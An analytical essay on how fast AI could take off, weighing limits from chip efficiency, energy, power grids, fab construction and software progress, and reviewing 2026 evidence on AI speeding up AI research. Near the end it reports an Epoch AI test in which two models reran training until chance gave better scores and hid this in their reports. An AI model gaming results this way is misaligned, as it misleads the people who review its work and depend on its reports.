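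But the two sides' estimates are closer for whole operations. Cannell thought 10^15 low-precision operations per joule already looked achievable for the arithmetic alone, and attributed most of the energy that chips use to moving data. NVIDIA's Blackwell performs about 10^13 four-bit operations per joule. If designers could eliminate nearly all the energy spent moving data, which is very doubtful, chips could become about a hundred times more efficient by Cannell's estimate.

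In a more pessimistic estimate from Sandia, a US national laboratory, conventional chips are only about a factor of 10 from their ultimate limit (Sandia, 2023, slides). This estimate covers low-level circuits, so it leaves out some of the savings possible from better chip design.

| Limit | Possible gain | Time to reach it at a doubling every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell, switching energy alone | 2.5 times | 4 years |
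| Sandia, low-level circuits | 10 times | 9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, low estimate | 50 times | 15 years |
| Cannell, arithmetic with almost no data movement | 100 times | 18 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 200 times | 21 years |
| Ho and colleagues, high estimate | 1,000 times | 27 years |
| Landauer's limit | 3.5 million times | 59 years |

The last row comes from physics, not from any particular kind of chip. Landauer's principle sets a minimum for the heat released when a computer erases one bit of information. At room temperature, 300 kelvin,

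*k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules*

One joule can therefore power at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. Forethought assumes 10 erasures per 8-bit operation. The operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, which loses about 8 bits, and the intermediate steps lose a little more. This gives a limit of 3.5 × 10^19 operations per joule. Forethought puts today's efficiency at 10^13 operations per joule, which leaves room for about six and a half orders of magnitude of improvement.

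Ordinary chips will not reach the Landauer figure. Storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, because random heat would otherwise flip it, and a real multiplier erases many more than 10 bits per multiplication. Even the best case for transistors in the model of Ho and colleagues, with no wires, is about 10^18 four-bit operations per joule, a thirtieth of the Landauer figure.

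Reversible computing could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit, because the limit applies only to operations that erase information. A reversible chip would keep the information and recover most of the energy stored in its circuits, but designers would have to rework those circuits substantially.

Software can also reduce the energy needed for a given result when chips stop improving. The IEA reports that software and hardware together have recently cut the energy per AI task at least tenfold a year. Hardware improvements of 30% a year can account for very little of that drop. Users have responded by giving AI harder work, such as making videos or running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

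### How far the energy on Earth would stretch

Forethought gets its ceiling of 5 orders of magnitude for chip production by multiplying two factors. AI used an estimated 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and this share might rise 100-fold, to between 10 and 30%. Solar power on Earth might then raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. The product is a factor of 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down.

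Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW puts AI's share at 0.9% already, if the chips run at full load. That share can then rise only 12- to 35-fold before it reaches 10 to 30%. Multiplying this by 3,000 gives a factor of 35,000 to 105,000, or 4.5 to 5 orders of magnitude. The rounded figure barely holds, but AI has already used some of the room for growth, and its power use doubles about every year.

The solar factor is also generous. Three thousand times today's electricity is 10,500 terawatts. Averaged over night, winter and clouds, a square metre of land receives about 180 watts of sunlight, so covering every continent with panels that convert 20% of it would yield about 5,400 terawatts. Reaching 10,500 would require covering much of the ocean too, or making far better panels. Covering 5% of the land, an area about the size of Australia, would supply 270 terawatts. That is still 9,000 times what AI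 draws now, or about four orders of magnitude.

Habryka's 10 to 20 orders of magnitude cannot be right for energy. The Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc of 1.28 × 10^14 square metres, at 1,361 watts per square metre:

*1,361 × 1.28 × 10^14 ≈ 1.7 × 10^17 watts*

The sunlight reaching Earth carries 5.8 million times the 30 GW that AI uses, so even using all of it for AI would increase compute by less than 7 orders of magnitude at constant efficiency.

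Another energy source, such as nuclear fusion, could not close the gap, because nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. Power use ten orders of magnitude above 30 GW would be about 1,700 times the sunlight the Earth receives. The Earth's surface would have to be at about 1,500°C to radiate that much heat away, which is hot enough to melt most rock. An increase of twenty orders of magnitude would require thousands of times the Sun's output.

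More efficient chips could make the lower end of the range achievable. With all the Earth's sunlight, compute could grow by about 9 orders of magnitude if chips became 200 times as efficient, or by about 13 if they reached Landauer's limit, though only part of that growth would come from making more chips.

The error hardly affects a takeoff of a few years. If AI's power supply doubled every year, it would take about 13 years to grow 10,000-fold, and solar panels on a twentieth of the land would be enough to supply that much power.

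### How fast anyone can add power

The world's electricity output grows by about 3% a year, which adds roughly 100 GW of average supply. On the current trend, AI's power needs would go from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to 57, 108 and 206 GW over the next three years. The increase in 2028 alone would take up nearly all of that year's growth in the world's electricity output. If chips had stopped becoming more efficient at the end of 2025, AI would reach that point a year earlier. Efficiency gains therefore delay this relatively little when compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

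The IEA expects much slower growth. In its central forecast, electricity use by AI data centres triples between 2025 and 2030, or grows 25% a year, although it also finds that the capacity of the most advanced sites more than tripled in the last 18 months. If electricity use grows 25% a year and chips become 30% more efficient each year, the compute in use could grow only about 1.6-fold a year. Without efficiency gains, it would double about every three years. Growth would then be slow, as Cannell expected, but the limit would be power lines and turbines rather than fabs.

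In the United States, the longest wait is often for permission to use the grid. Before a new plant or data centre connects, the grid operator must study how it will change the flow of power. The median wait for a power plant has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months, according to Works in Progress. In Northern Virginia, data centres can wait up to seven years (CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*). New gas plants will not relieve the shortage soon. SemiAnalysis expects the US to add less than 10 GW of gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027.

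AI companies have responded by building their own power plants beside the data centres. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for such plants, about 20 GW of them placed in the second quarter of 2026. Only about 3 GW of US computing capacity will run this way by the end of the year. An isolated site needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, in case some machines fail, so 75 GW of equipment could supply perhaps 44 to 58 GW if developers built all of it. That is closer to the IEA's estimate, which expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas by 2030.

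These plants can be built quickly. An analyst at the energy consultancy Rystad told Xinhua that a data centre with generators converted from old aircraft engines can start within two years. xAI has already installed eight such generators in Mississippi. The sites that Epoch AI tracks take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, whereas a new fab takes four to five years.

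Companies can afford to waste fuel and money for speed. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $5 billion and that the data centre's AI brings in up to $100 billion a year, so revenue could cover the plant's cost in under three weeks. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang gave a much lower figure of about $10 billion in lost revenue for each quarter's delay, but even at that rate, revenue would cover the plant's cost in about six weeks.

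Data centres could also get more power from the existing grid, because utilities build it to meet a few hours of peak demand. Ostrovsky reports that the US grid could supply data centres with another 76 GW if they partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual energy use by 0.25%. That cut equals 22 hours of full shutdown a year. Few data centres do this so far, because stopping and restarting large AI jobs is technically difficult.

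### What a training run would need in 2030

Forecasts of the power needed for the largest training run of 2030 are fairly close. In a report, Epoch AI and EPRI, the research institute of the US power industry, expected it to need 4 to 16 GW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates to 9 GW for the leading system, and Ostrovsky gives 10 GW. In the same report, Epoch AI and EPRI expected total US power capacity for AI to grow from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems. Ostrovsky thinks 100 GW is possible.

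Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of the power needed for a training run in 2030 depends heavily on efficiency gains. It starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 MW. A run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, shorter number formats to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would draw roughly 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1's, or about 6 GW.

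If efficiency had stopped improving with the H100, the same run would need about 23 GW. If it stops now, after two more years of gains at the assumed rate, the run would need about 14 GW, still within the range of 4 to 16 GW. That is twice the capacity of the largest US power station, so developers would have to split the run among several sites linked by optical fibre. A halt in efficiency gains would roughly double the power needed in 2030 and multiply the power needed in 2040 by more than 30.

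### Whether power or chips run short first

In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs before chip production did. CSIS agreed, reporting that the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already had. Xinhua wrote in November 2026 that power had replaced chips as the bottleneck in the US. Elon Musk said much the same earlier in the year, and Anthropic listed access to power as a business risk when it filed to sell shares. Morgan Stanley expects US data centres to need 97 GW by 2028 and to fall 70 GW short. Counting the data centres' own gas plants, fuel cells and nuclear projects reduces the expected shortfall to 33 GW.

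Chip buyers' behaviour suggests that chip supply limits compute more than power does, at least for 2026. Memory and wafers have both been in short supply, and buyers would have little reason to compete for chips they couldn't switch on if power were the main limit. Some may be ordering chips early for sites that will open late, so this evidence isn't conclusive, but it fits the view of TSMC's C. C. Wei that wafers are the bottleneck. Probably chips limit the world total, while power limits where and when American sites can open.

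A power shortage is easier to work around than a shortage of EUV machines, because many companies supply generating equipment and an EUV machine has no substitute. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centres, up from 12 a year before. They sell turbines, piston engines and fuel cells, and a developer who cannot get one type can often use another.

That could change as chip production grows. By the earlier estimate, the EUV machines that ASML plans to ship in 2028 could make 82 million two-die GPUs a year. At 2.5 kilowatts each, those GPUs would need about 205 GW of new power every year, twice the current growth in the world's electricity supply. Memory supply will probably prevent anyone from making that many. But if chipmakers started using the wafers that now go into phones and laptops for AI chips, power would run short well before they had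 used them all.

### Local opposition

Neighbours and regulators can delay power projects even when companies have the money and the machines. In New Mexico, regulators blocked permits for a gas pipeline to a large data centre. Xinhua reports that Oracle, which is to use the site, gave the developer notice of force majeure (events beyond a company's control) in September and will postpone its payments if the site isn't ready in 2028. According to Holbrook and colleagues, permit delays had also forced the project to switch to fuel cells, which pollute less.

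People have good reasons to object to data centres near their homes. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in parts of Memphis after xAI installed gas turbines for its first Colossus data centre. The effect on electricity bills is less clear. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year before, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Yet between 2020 and 2025, states with many data centres often had smaller price rises than the rest of the country, because more customers shared the cost of the grid.

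So far, opposition has mostly led developers to move projects or change their equipment. For Colossus 2, xAI put the data centre in Memphis and the power plant just across the state line in Mississippi, where officials let the turbines run for up to a year without an air permit. In March 2026 Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW, but opponents are challenging the earlier exemption in federal court.

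## What slower hardware growth would do to takeoff speed

Cannell concludes by arguing that slow growth in fabs would make takeoff slow. Takeoff could still be fast if software improves enough or if AI itself speeds up chip production.

### When spending stops growing

The compute that a company can buy depends on its budget and on what each dollar buys:

*compute growth = growth in spending × growth in price-performance*

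Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on LessWrong, used this relation to estimate what happens when budgets level off. The leading training systems of 2024 had about 100,000 H100s and cost $4–5 billion. The 2026 system in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwells and cost $22–35 billion, about six times the cost for 14 times the compute. If the cost kept rising sixfold every two years, a leading system would cost $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the $150 billion system was borderline plausible, but expected growth to stop before the $900 billion one unless AI had become an enormous commercial success or companies pooled their money.

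Once spending is flat, only price-performance still adds compute, and Nesov put its growth at 2.2-fold every two years. On a logarithmic scale,

*ln 14 ÷ ln 2.2 ≈ 3.3*

so training compute would grow about 3.3 times more slowly. A 2,000-fold increase takes less than six years at the fast rate and about 19 at the slow one. The 2.2 agrees with Epoch AI's later finding that performance per dollar rose 49% a year.

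The whole industry would slow down less than the leading companies. Its yearly output of compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and if only the 49% annual growth remained, growth would be about 2.3 times slower. The leading companies' compute has been growing faster because they have also been taking a larger share of the world's total. Epoch AI thinks this may stop adding to their growth within a few years.

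Nesov expected the slowdown in 2027–2029, but it may come later. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's building plans as a test case and concludes that a lack of money is unlikely to be the first thing to stop compute growth. But capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so it has limited room to grow in an economy of today's size.

One reader thought Nesov's estimate was too optimistic. Better chips require more and more research, which chip sales pay for, so hardware improvement could almost stop if sales stop growing. Nesov answered that advances in chipmaking take many years, so research funded by the current boom has hardly had any effect yet. The historical record also suggests that progress would slow rather than stop. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing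 power of a chip rose a million-fold. Each doubling of investment came with nearly five doublings of computing power.

If that investment is a fair measure of research, the industry's accumulated research equaled about 14 years of spending at its final rate. Doubling that total on a flat budget would take another 14 years, and chips would improve by about five doublings in that time instead of seven. The next five doublings would take 28 years. These estimates are probably optimistic, since research becomes less productive as transistors approach their smallest workable size.

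Another reader expected a one-time fourfold gain in price-performance as competition reduced NVIDIA's profit margins. Nesov replied that chips are only part of the cost of a data centre. At 40% a year, a 2,000-fold gain would take 22.5 years. Removing every avoidable margin might make a training system 60% cheaper, which would shorten that by less than three years. If margins fell before 2030, the boom would be faster and growth would slow more sharply afterwards. Nesov was also wary of setting aside particular savings as one-offs, because Moore's law probably consisted largely of such savings.

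The two forecasts both have compute for the leading systems growing about 1.55-fold a year until 2045. One multiplies annual growth factors of 1.3 for chip production and 1.2 for better hardware, and the other multiplies 1.1 for spending by 1.4 for price-performance. Both assume that AI will not transform the economy before then, so they describe a world without a takeoff.

AI progress would slow less than compute growth, because software also improves. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training compute has recently grown 4.2-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. At those rates, effective compute, which combines the two, grows 1,000-fold in 2.7 years, which they count as one "GPT-sized" jump, like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year and software kept improving at the same rate, the same jump would take 4.6 years. Whether software could keep improving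 that fast with less new hardware is disputed.

### Ten times the labour, the same machines

The forecasts so far leave out AI's own work. In a LessWrong discussion, one reader argued that labour accounts for only 20–30% of the cost of a modern fab, so a shortage of people can't be the main thing holding chip production back. Another replied that a low share of cost doesn't show this. In a Cobb–Douglas model with a labour share of 0.25,

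*output = labour^0.25 × capital^0.75*

and labour gets a quarter of the income however scarce it is. If machines are easy to multiply and workers are not, machines accumulate until all the investment goes into replacing worn-out ones. Output then stops growing for lack of workers, and labour's share is still 25%.

AI would make labour plentiful while machines stayed scarce. With the same machines, ten times the labour raises output by a factor of 10^0.25, or about 1.8, and doubling output takes 16 times the labour.

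Cobb–Douglas, which rules out true bottlenecks, may exaggerate even this gain. A more general formula, called CES (constant elasticity of substitution), adds a parameter ρ for how easily one input can replace the other:

*output = (0.25 × labour^ρ + 0.75 × capital^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

When ρ is 0, this becomes Cobb–Douglas. When ρ is negative, there is a limit to how much extra labour can raise output. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* cites a 2014 estimate by Oberfield and Raval for US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If chip production is similar, ten times the labour raises output by half, and unlimited labour about doubles it.

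| AI labour | Same machines, Cobb–Douglas | Same machines, ρ of −0.4 | Machines multiplied too |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 10 | × 1.8 | × 1.5 | × 10 |
| × 100 | × 3.2 | × 1.8 | × 100 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | × 2 | no ceiling in the model |

The last column is the same for every value of ρ because ten times the workers with ten times the machines make ten times as many chips, however poorly workers and machines substitute for each other. Economists call this constant returns to scale, and 80,000 Hours reports that it is widely accepted and has empirical support.

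Getting from the first columns to the last takes time. Suppose that a fifth of the machines wear out each year, that investment has been just enough to replace them, and that chipmakers keep reinvesting the same share of their output. Labour then suddenly rises tenfold. In the Cobb–Douglas model, output immediately rises to 1.8 times its original level, reaches 2.9 times after five years and 5 times after fifteen, and eventually approaches ten times that level. Investors would surely put in more money, and AI labour would itself grow as new chips came into use, so real growth could be much faster, depending on how quickly the industry can build machines.

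The two camps reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about the supply of specialised machines, and neither makes an arithmetic mistake. Cannell and the Samsung engineer assume the supply is nearly fixed, while Forethought assumes robots can build these machines too. Given ASML's delivery plans, a nearly fixed supply is the better assumption for the next two or three years, but it would be hard to defend over fifteen years with capable robots.

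### Software gains on existing chips

The most important gap in Cannell's argument is that a takeoff might not need new hardware. Cannell acknowledged this by calling the remaining room for software improvement the main crux.

AI companies already own enough chips to run a very large staff of AI researchers. 80,000 Hours estimates that if current models could match a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could run the equivalent of millions of them, while probably fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI research. These AI researchers would look for more efficient algorithms. Each improvement would let the same chips run more or better researchers, who would find the next improvement. The main delay in this loop is training each new model, though changes made after the main training run take much less time.

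The loop can still fade, because better algorithms become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Whether it does depends again on *r*, with research effort as the input and software efficiency as the output. Suppose the first doubling takes three months and AI does all the research. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, and software becomes a million times as efficient in about two years. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and the same gain takes about 40 years.

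The estimates fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI range of 0.8 to 3.5 for several areas of AI, and an estimate by Davidson and Houlden of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites newer work by Ho and Whitfill, with central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields. Those newer estimates support acceleration, but the data are limited and the models are simple. The 50% chance that Davidson and colleagues give the software loop seems reasonable, and perhaps slightly low if the newer estimates are right.

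They also estimate how far software could improve before it reaches a limit. Human learning takes roughly 10^24 FLOP from birth to adulthood. If the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 FLOP to train, it learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so matching human efficiency would be an improvement of 5 OOMs. They guess, with very wide uncertainty, that another 7 OOMs are possible beyond human efficiency. The total of about 12 OOMs equals four GPT-sized jumps and is more than twice the 5 OOMs they think could come from making more chips on Earth.

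Cannell's view that the brain already learns about as efficiently as possible would remove most of the last 7 OOMs, but not the first 5. If anything, it strengthens the case for those 5, since a brain that learns with so little computation is evidence that AI could do the same. Cannell could reply that AI will reach human level only after its training has become nearly as efficient as the brain's, leaving little catching up for the takeoff.

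80,000 Hours describes a March 2025 estimate by Davidson that is more moderate than the 12 OOMs suggest. He estimates that AI would most likely make three years of progress in one year, and possibly ten. Since better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to run models at least threefold each year, three years' progress would turn 10 million digital workers into 270 million on the same chips, without any new fabs.

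### Research also needs chips

The best objection to the software loop is that AI research needs compute for experiments, because researchers rarely know in advance which ideas will work. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips would spend most of their time waiting for results. Good ideas also get harder to find, so each new one would take more experiments than the last.

This is the problem of the fab with too few machines, moved to a laboratory. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies the CES formula to it, with labour and compute given equal weight. If research labour becomes unlimited while compute stays fixed, the pace of software progress can rise at most to

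*maximum speed-up = 2^(−1/ρ)*

With the manufacturing figure of −0.4, research could never go more than about 6 times faster than today. At −0.2 the ceiling is 32 times, at −0.1 it is about 1,000 times, and at 0 there is no ceiling. A sixfold speedup would also get harder to sustain, because progress would slow as ideas ran out.

The essay gives several reasons to think research is less restricted than a factory. The economic estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, but a software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure only the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers would become smarter and think faster too. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. More efficient algorithms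 also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same number of chips.

Sceptics can answer that small experiments don't show what will work in the largest models. If a useful experiment must use, say, 1% of a company's compute, then better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments the company can run. The essay replies that algorithmic progress should then have slowed over the past decade, but apparently didn't. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen.

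A comment under the essay points out that the formula also limits how much extra compute can help a fixed number of researchers, because it treats labour and compute alike. With a ρ of −0.4, replacing an abacus with a data centre of modern GPUs would speed up today's staff only a few times, which is absurd. The comment estimates that compute for AI experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude in thirteen years and research labour by three or four, and the simple formula handles such large changes badly. This counts against the precise ceilings, but it doesn't show that experiments are unimportant.

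Direct measurements haven't settled the question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In its basic model, compute and labour can replace each other fairly well. In a version that accounts for the growing size of leading models, they are complements, and a shortage of compute would stop the loop. Besides a shortage of compute for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers shortages for running the AI researchers and for training the models they design, either of which could also stop the loop.

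The essay concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a shortage of compute makes little difference until AI labour exceeds the human contribution by about five orders of magnitude. The essay estimates a 10 to 40% chance of gaining at least five orders of magnitude of effective compute in under a year without more hardware. If ρ is lower, slower hardware growth also slows software progress, and much of Cannell's conclusion holds.

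### What happened to AI research in 2026

This debate had almost no evidence from inside AI companies until November 2026, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* provided some. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR's main finding is that Anthropic has been improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration (results summarised in Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

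The doubling is far from certain. It rests on an index of many benchmarks, and different analyses of the index give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR sees two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first would mean that some of the measured acceleration isn't real. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

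Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of overall AI progress takes about ten times as much research labour. Software is only one part of AI progress, so it would have to advance two to three times as fast to produce the doubling alone. If experiments matter as much as labour in software research, labour would have to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Sustaining the pace as ideas get harder to find takes still more labour, which brings the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelve times.

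Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, starts from code output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but if the new code is as good as the old, all of Kwa's models imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. That is compatible with Cotra's figure of ten or a much smaller number.

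Cotra's calculation contains the compute objection in numbers. A tenfold increase in labour produces only a two- to threefold increase in the pace of software progress, because the experiments didn't multiply with it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that they partly did. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

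*software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

Tripling the pace of software progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour if research compute stays the same, but only three times as much if research compute also triples. Tadepalli concludes that accounting for growth in research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. This doesn't directly contradict METR, whose confident statement is about training compute, not research compute. Tadepalli's conclusion rests on what Anthropic had reason to do, so figures for the company's research compute could prove it wrong.

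If Tadepalli is right, the hardware boom partly caused the 2026 acceleration. In that case, software progress could keep accelerating while companies shift chips from other uses into research, but further acceleration after that would require more chips.

AI that speeds up researchers can't necessarily replace them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could carry out a whole research project. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a training technique. It compared their results with a recent method by human researchers, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method.

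Neither model came close to matching the human method. Sol achieved 35% of its gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much Sol's technique slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and they hid this in their reports or mentioned it only in passing. Two newer models had probably seen the human method during training and still didn't match it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and warns that most tests of AI research use tasks where success is easy to check.

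These results fit METR's better than they seem to. At Anthropic, people still choose the problems and judge the results, while AI does much of the work in between. The full software loop has no people in it, and the equations for *r* assume that AI has replaced them completely. Epoch AI tested a single problem, with a modest amount of compute and models weaker than those now available, so its result could soon be out of date. But when an AI misreports its results, people have more checking to do, and that remaining human work can hold up an otherwise automated process.

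The recent trend still favours the software loop. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Cotra points out that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that neither ideas nor compute for experiments becomes scarce, and some of the evidence on that is in the redacted pages.

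### Three paths, compared by doubling time

80,000 Hours describes two main camps. People with a background in mathematics, philosophy or computer science tend to expect a software explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. Those with a background in economics more often expect growth driven by chips and robots to speed up over 5 to 20 years. Davidson and colleagues add a third possibility, in which software advances quickly at first, but further progress then depends on more hardware.

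The table compares how long effective compute takes to double in three cases: a fast software phase, hardware growth at the present 2.5-fold a year, and slower hardware growth at 1.5-fold a year. It assumes that the software phase adds 3 orders of magnitude every six months, which is one reading of the phrase "over months".

| Path | First 1,000-fold gain | Doubling time | Next 1,000-fold gain | Doubling time |
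|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software first | 6 months | 18 days | 6 months | 18 days |
| Gradual expansion of the whole chain | 2.7 to 4.6 years | 3 to 6 months | less than the first | months or less |
| Software, then a stall | 6 months | 18 days | 7.5 to 17 years | 9 to 20 months |

On the first path, software improves a million-fold in a year. If each generation of models takes three months to train, there is time for only four, and each must be about 30 times as efficient as the one before. That is a large jump, but some improvements don't need a new training run. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that selected techniques applied after training are worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. By the time software reached its limits, AI could have redesigned chip production enough to shorten the later delays. Today's slow fab construction would then have almost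 no effect on takeoff speed.

On the gradual path, software keeps improving but never fast enough to accelerate by itself, so growth speeds up only as AI takes over chip design and then physical work. The number of new fabs matters from the start. Cannell's conclusion fits this path best, at least for the first several years, although 4.6 years for a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is slow only by the standards of AI.

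The speed of building fabs matters most if software progress stalls. Suppose software gains 3 OOMs, and then researchers run out of ideas or of compute to test them. If the next 3 OOMs must come from more hardware, they take seven and a half years at the current growth rate of compute and seventeen at the slower one. Whether this counts as a slow takeoff depends on how much the first 3 OOMs, one GPT-sized jump, improve AI that already matches top human researchers. If one such jump takes AI far beyond human ability, the takeoff is over before the stall begins. If it takes two or three, most of the takeoff happens at the rate the chip industry adds compute.

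AI could shorten the stall by designing better chips, which existing fabs could start making within weeks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that such designs could add about two orders of magnitude with current kinds of technology. But it would take roughly a year to produce as many new chips as the world already has.

A lack of robots could lengthen takeoff. According to 80,000 Hours, digital workers alone eventually run out of useful things to do, once everyone has the equivalent of a hundred PhDs checking every small decision. Another chip would then earn less than it cost to make, and companies would stop ordering new fabs even if ASML could supply more machines.
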